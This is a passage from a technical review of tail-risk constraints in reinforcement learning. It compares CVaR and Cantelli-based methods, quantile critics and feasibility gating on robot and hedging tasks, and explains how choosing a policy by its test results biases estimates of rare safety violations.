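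Those policies had a single parameter. Davar and colleagues measured the effect of each parameter by changing it slightly and running all the episodes again, so a network with 10,000 parameters would need 20 million episodes per update. Pérez Mendoza and Godin avoided these reruns in October 2026 by computing the effects of all parameters at once from the same episodes. They trained two hedging networks to minimize the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, using a fitted tail to estimate that average for one network and averaging the losses directly for the other.

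On 100,000 fresh price paths, the two networks had the same mean error, −1.31, and similar 95th percentiles, 6.11 and 6.23. On 3,000 paths chosen for extreme price rises that occur once in 1,000, the fitted tail reduced the mean error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest error from 114 to 84. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that ordinary risk does not fall by the same amount. Their statistics for the 100,000 paths omit the average of the worst 0.1% of errors, the quantity both networks were trained to minimize.

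Tangri and Calliess object to CVaR constraints because an estimate of CVaR(ε) uses only a fraction ε of the episodes. At ε = 0.02, a batch of 1,000 episodes provides 20 useful ones, and the relative variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(εN) as ε shrinks. Their own constraint, from Cantelli's inequality, uses every episode with a nonzero cost:

mean + (standard deviation) × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ cost limit.

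At ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With 30 seeds on each of three tasks, the method kept the violation rate within 2% for 100%, 87% and 87% of seeds. A version of CPO that constrains CVaR did so for 0%, 87% and 53%. But the method's return was lower on every task. On the navigation task it was 4.0, compared with 6.4 for the CVaR version and 69 with no constraint.

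The claim of lower noise depends on a moderate spread of nonzero costs, and rare severe violations make that spread large. For the policy with a cost of 10 in 999 episodes and 1,000 in one, the estimated mean squared cost has a relative variance of about 826/N. The relative variance is 999/N for a count of the violations, so the estimated variance is almost as noisy as the count.

BCPPO, the algorithm Hou and colleagues tested, penalizes uncertainty about future cost rather than tail costs. It trains five networks to predict future cost, each on a different random selection of the data, and discourages actions on which their predictions disagree. A random hazard that occurs often enough for the networks to learn about it causes little disagreement, so the penalty does not target it. The algorithm also multiplies the penalty by the Lagrange multiplier on the mean cost, which is zero whenever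 the mean is well within budget. On the four-legged robot, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of logged updates, so the penalty contributed almost nothing to BCPPO's results on that task. Hou and colleagues state that it provides no safety guarantee.

### When training could control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested how far stronger constraints could reduce the tail on navigation tasks. Their 38 training runs covered four families of constraint.

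| Family | How it constrains the policy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | Pursues reward only in states from which a network predicts the robot can stay safe | 13 |
| Budget in the state | Tells the policy how much budget is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once it is spent | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | Adjusts the multiplier using the tail of the last ten episode costs instead of the mean | 12 |
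| Quantile critic | Predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each action and penalizes the highest | 9 |

None of the 17 settings measured after training on the task with eight hazards had a CVaR(0.1) within the budget of 25. As the penalties grew, the return fell toward zero, but the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130 and often rose, so the robot was unsafe even when it gave up on the goal. On the button task, the two families tested had returns near zero and worst-decile costs between 200 and 420.

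On the running tasks, by contrast, OQ-SAC kept the tail within budget on every seed for three of the four tasks, and on four of five seeds for the other. On HalfCheetah, it reduced the worst-decile cost from 597 under ordinary SAC-Lagrangian to zero, with a return of 2,868.

However, training did not have to target the tail to achieve this. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized the mean cost was just as safe on the two tasks where they tried it. Single runs of SAC-Lagrangian with a training budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25 were also just as safe, although the return on HalfCheetah was then only 1,693. Their version of WCSAC had zero cost on HalfCheetah, where Gao and colleagues had found large violations, but a worst-decile cost of 180 on Hopper. An algorithm's results evidently depend a great deal on its implementation.

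Tetteh and Fleming argue that training can control the tail when safe episodes with a high return are frequent. Under OQ-SAC, 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of those on another running task were safe, with median returns above 2,900. On the harder hazard task, safe episodes achieved almost no return. On the button task, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return.

This explanation nearly restates the result. If the ten worst of 100 episodes average at most 25, no more than nine can exceed 25, so at least 91 are safe by definition. A stronger test would be to predict before training which tasks are controllable, for instance from the share of layouts that have a safe route to the goal.

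Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on the simpler navigation task. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27, while its worst-decile cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the worst-decile cost reached 397. The trend fits their explanation, but it comes from one seed, the result for two hazards does not follow it, and no setting was safe.

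They also point out that every task with a controllable tail was a running task, so any other difference between running and navigation could be the cause. Training length is another possible cause, since they trained for a million steps and Gao and colleagues trained for ten million. The results are good evidence that these methods fail on crowded navigation tasks under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that no method can succeed.

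### Which results come from separate tests

A violation rate measured during training does not describe the finished policy, so evaluators should check which episodes a claim of a small tail is based on.

| Source | Tail statistic | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Share of episodes over budget | Training |
| Tangri and Calliess | Share of episodes over a cost limit | Second half of training |
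| Davar and colleagues | Error in the policy and its estimated CVaR | Training, compared with a known or simulated optimum |
| Pérez Mendoza and Godin | Percentiles and maximum of the hedging error | 100,000 separate paths and 3,000 extreme ones |
| Hou and colleagues | Highest cost | 20 separate episodes per policy |
| Tetteh and Fleming | Average of the ten highest costs | 100 separate episodes per policy |

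Even the separate tests of robot policies are too short to give much information about rare events. If none of the 100 episodes has a severe violation, the counting bound is 1 in 34 episodes. With only 20 episodes, it is 1 in 7.

### Choosing the policy with the smallest tail

Separate test episodes can still mislead if the developer uses them to choose the policy. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies that all have the same tail as the running example, with a severe violation once in 8,600 episodes. The developer tests each policy on its own set of 2,000 episodes and keeps the one with the lowest fitted rate.

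The logarithm of each estimate has a standard error of about 1.3. If these logarithms are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value. So the chosen policy will typically have an estimated rate of about 1 in 100,000, nearly 12 times too low, although it is no safer than the other 19. The delta method would give a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 11,500, still below the true rate.

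Counting violations has the same problem. If all 20 policies have a true rate just above 1 in 668, the chance that at least one shows no violations in its test is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A developer who reports the bound for that policy as if no others had been tested will be wrong 64% of the time instead of 5%.

Choosing among checkpoints of one run, or among settings of an algorithm, has the same effect. The bias is smaller if the estimates tend to rise and fall together, as they may when all the policies are tested on the same layouts. If the policies differ in risk, choosing the lowest estimate tends to find a safer policy, but that estimate is still too low on average.

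Tetteh and Fleming's test of lower training budgets is a mild case of such selection. For each algorithm and task, they tried three budgets and reported the policy with the highest return among those whose tail was within 25 on the same 100 episodes. They could therefore have reported a policy that passed by luck. Training on an estimated tail carries a similar risk, because an update that lowers the estimate by chance looks as good as one that makes the policy safer.

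The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy on fresh episodes and base the estimate on those alone. In the example, this takes 2,000 more episodes, or 42,000 in total, and if the new episodes contain no severe violations, the bound of 1 in 668 holds again. The remedy works only once, because a developer who moves on to the runner-up after a bad result is selecting again.

If fresh episodes are unavailable, the developer can apply a Bonferroni correction for the 20 policies compared. Each bound then needs 99.75% confidence, so a clean test of 2,000 episodes can only bound the violation rate at 1 in 334. Restoring the bound of 1 in 668 would take 4,000 clean episodes for the chosen policy. Because the developer doesn't know in advance which policy that will be, all 20 would need testing, for a total of 80,000 episodes. For the fitted tail, the corrected upper limit is about 40 times the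 estimate instead of 8.7 times, so the chosen policy's estimate of 1 in 100,000 has an upper limit of about 1 in 2,500. The correction remains valid when the policies share test layouts, but it must count every policy, seed and checkpoint the developer compared, including those left out of the final results.
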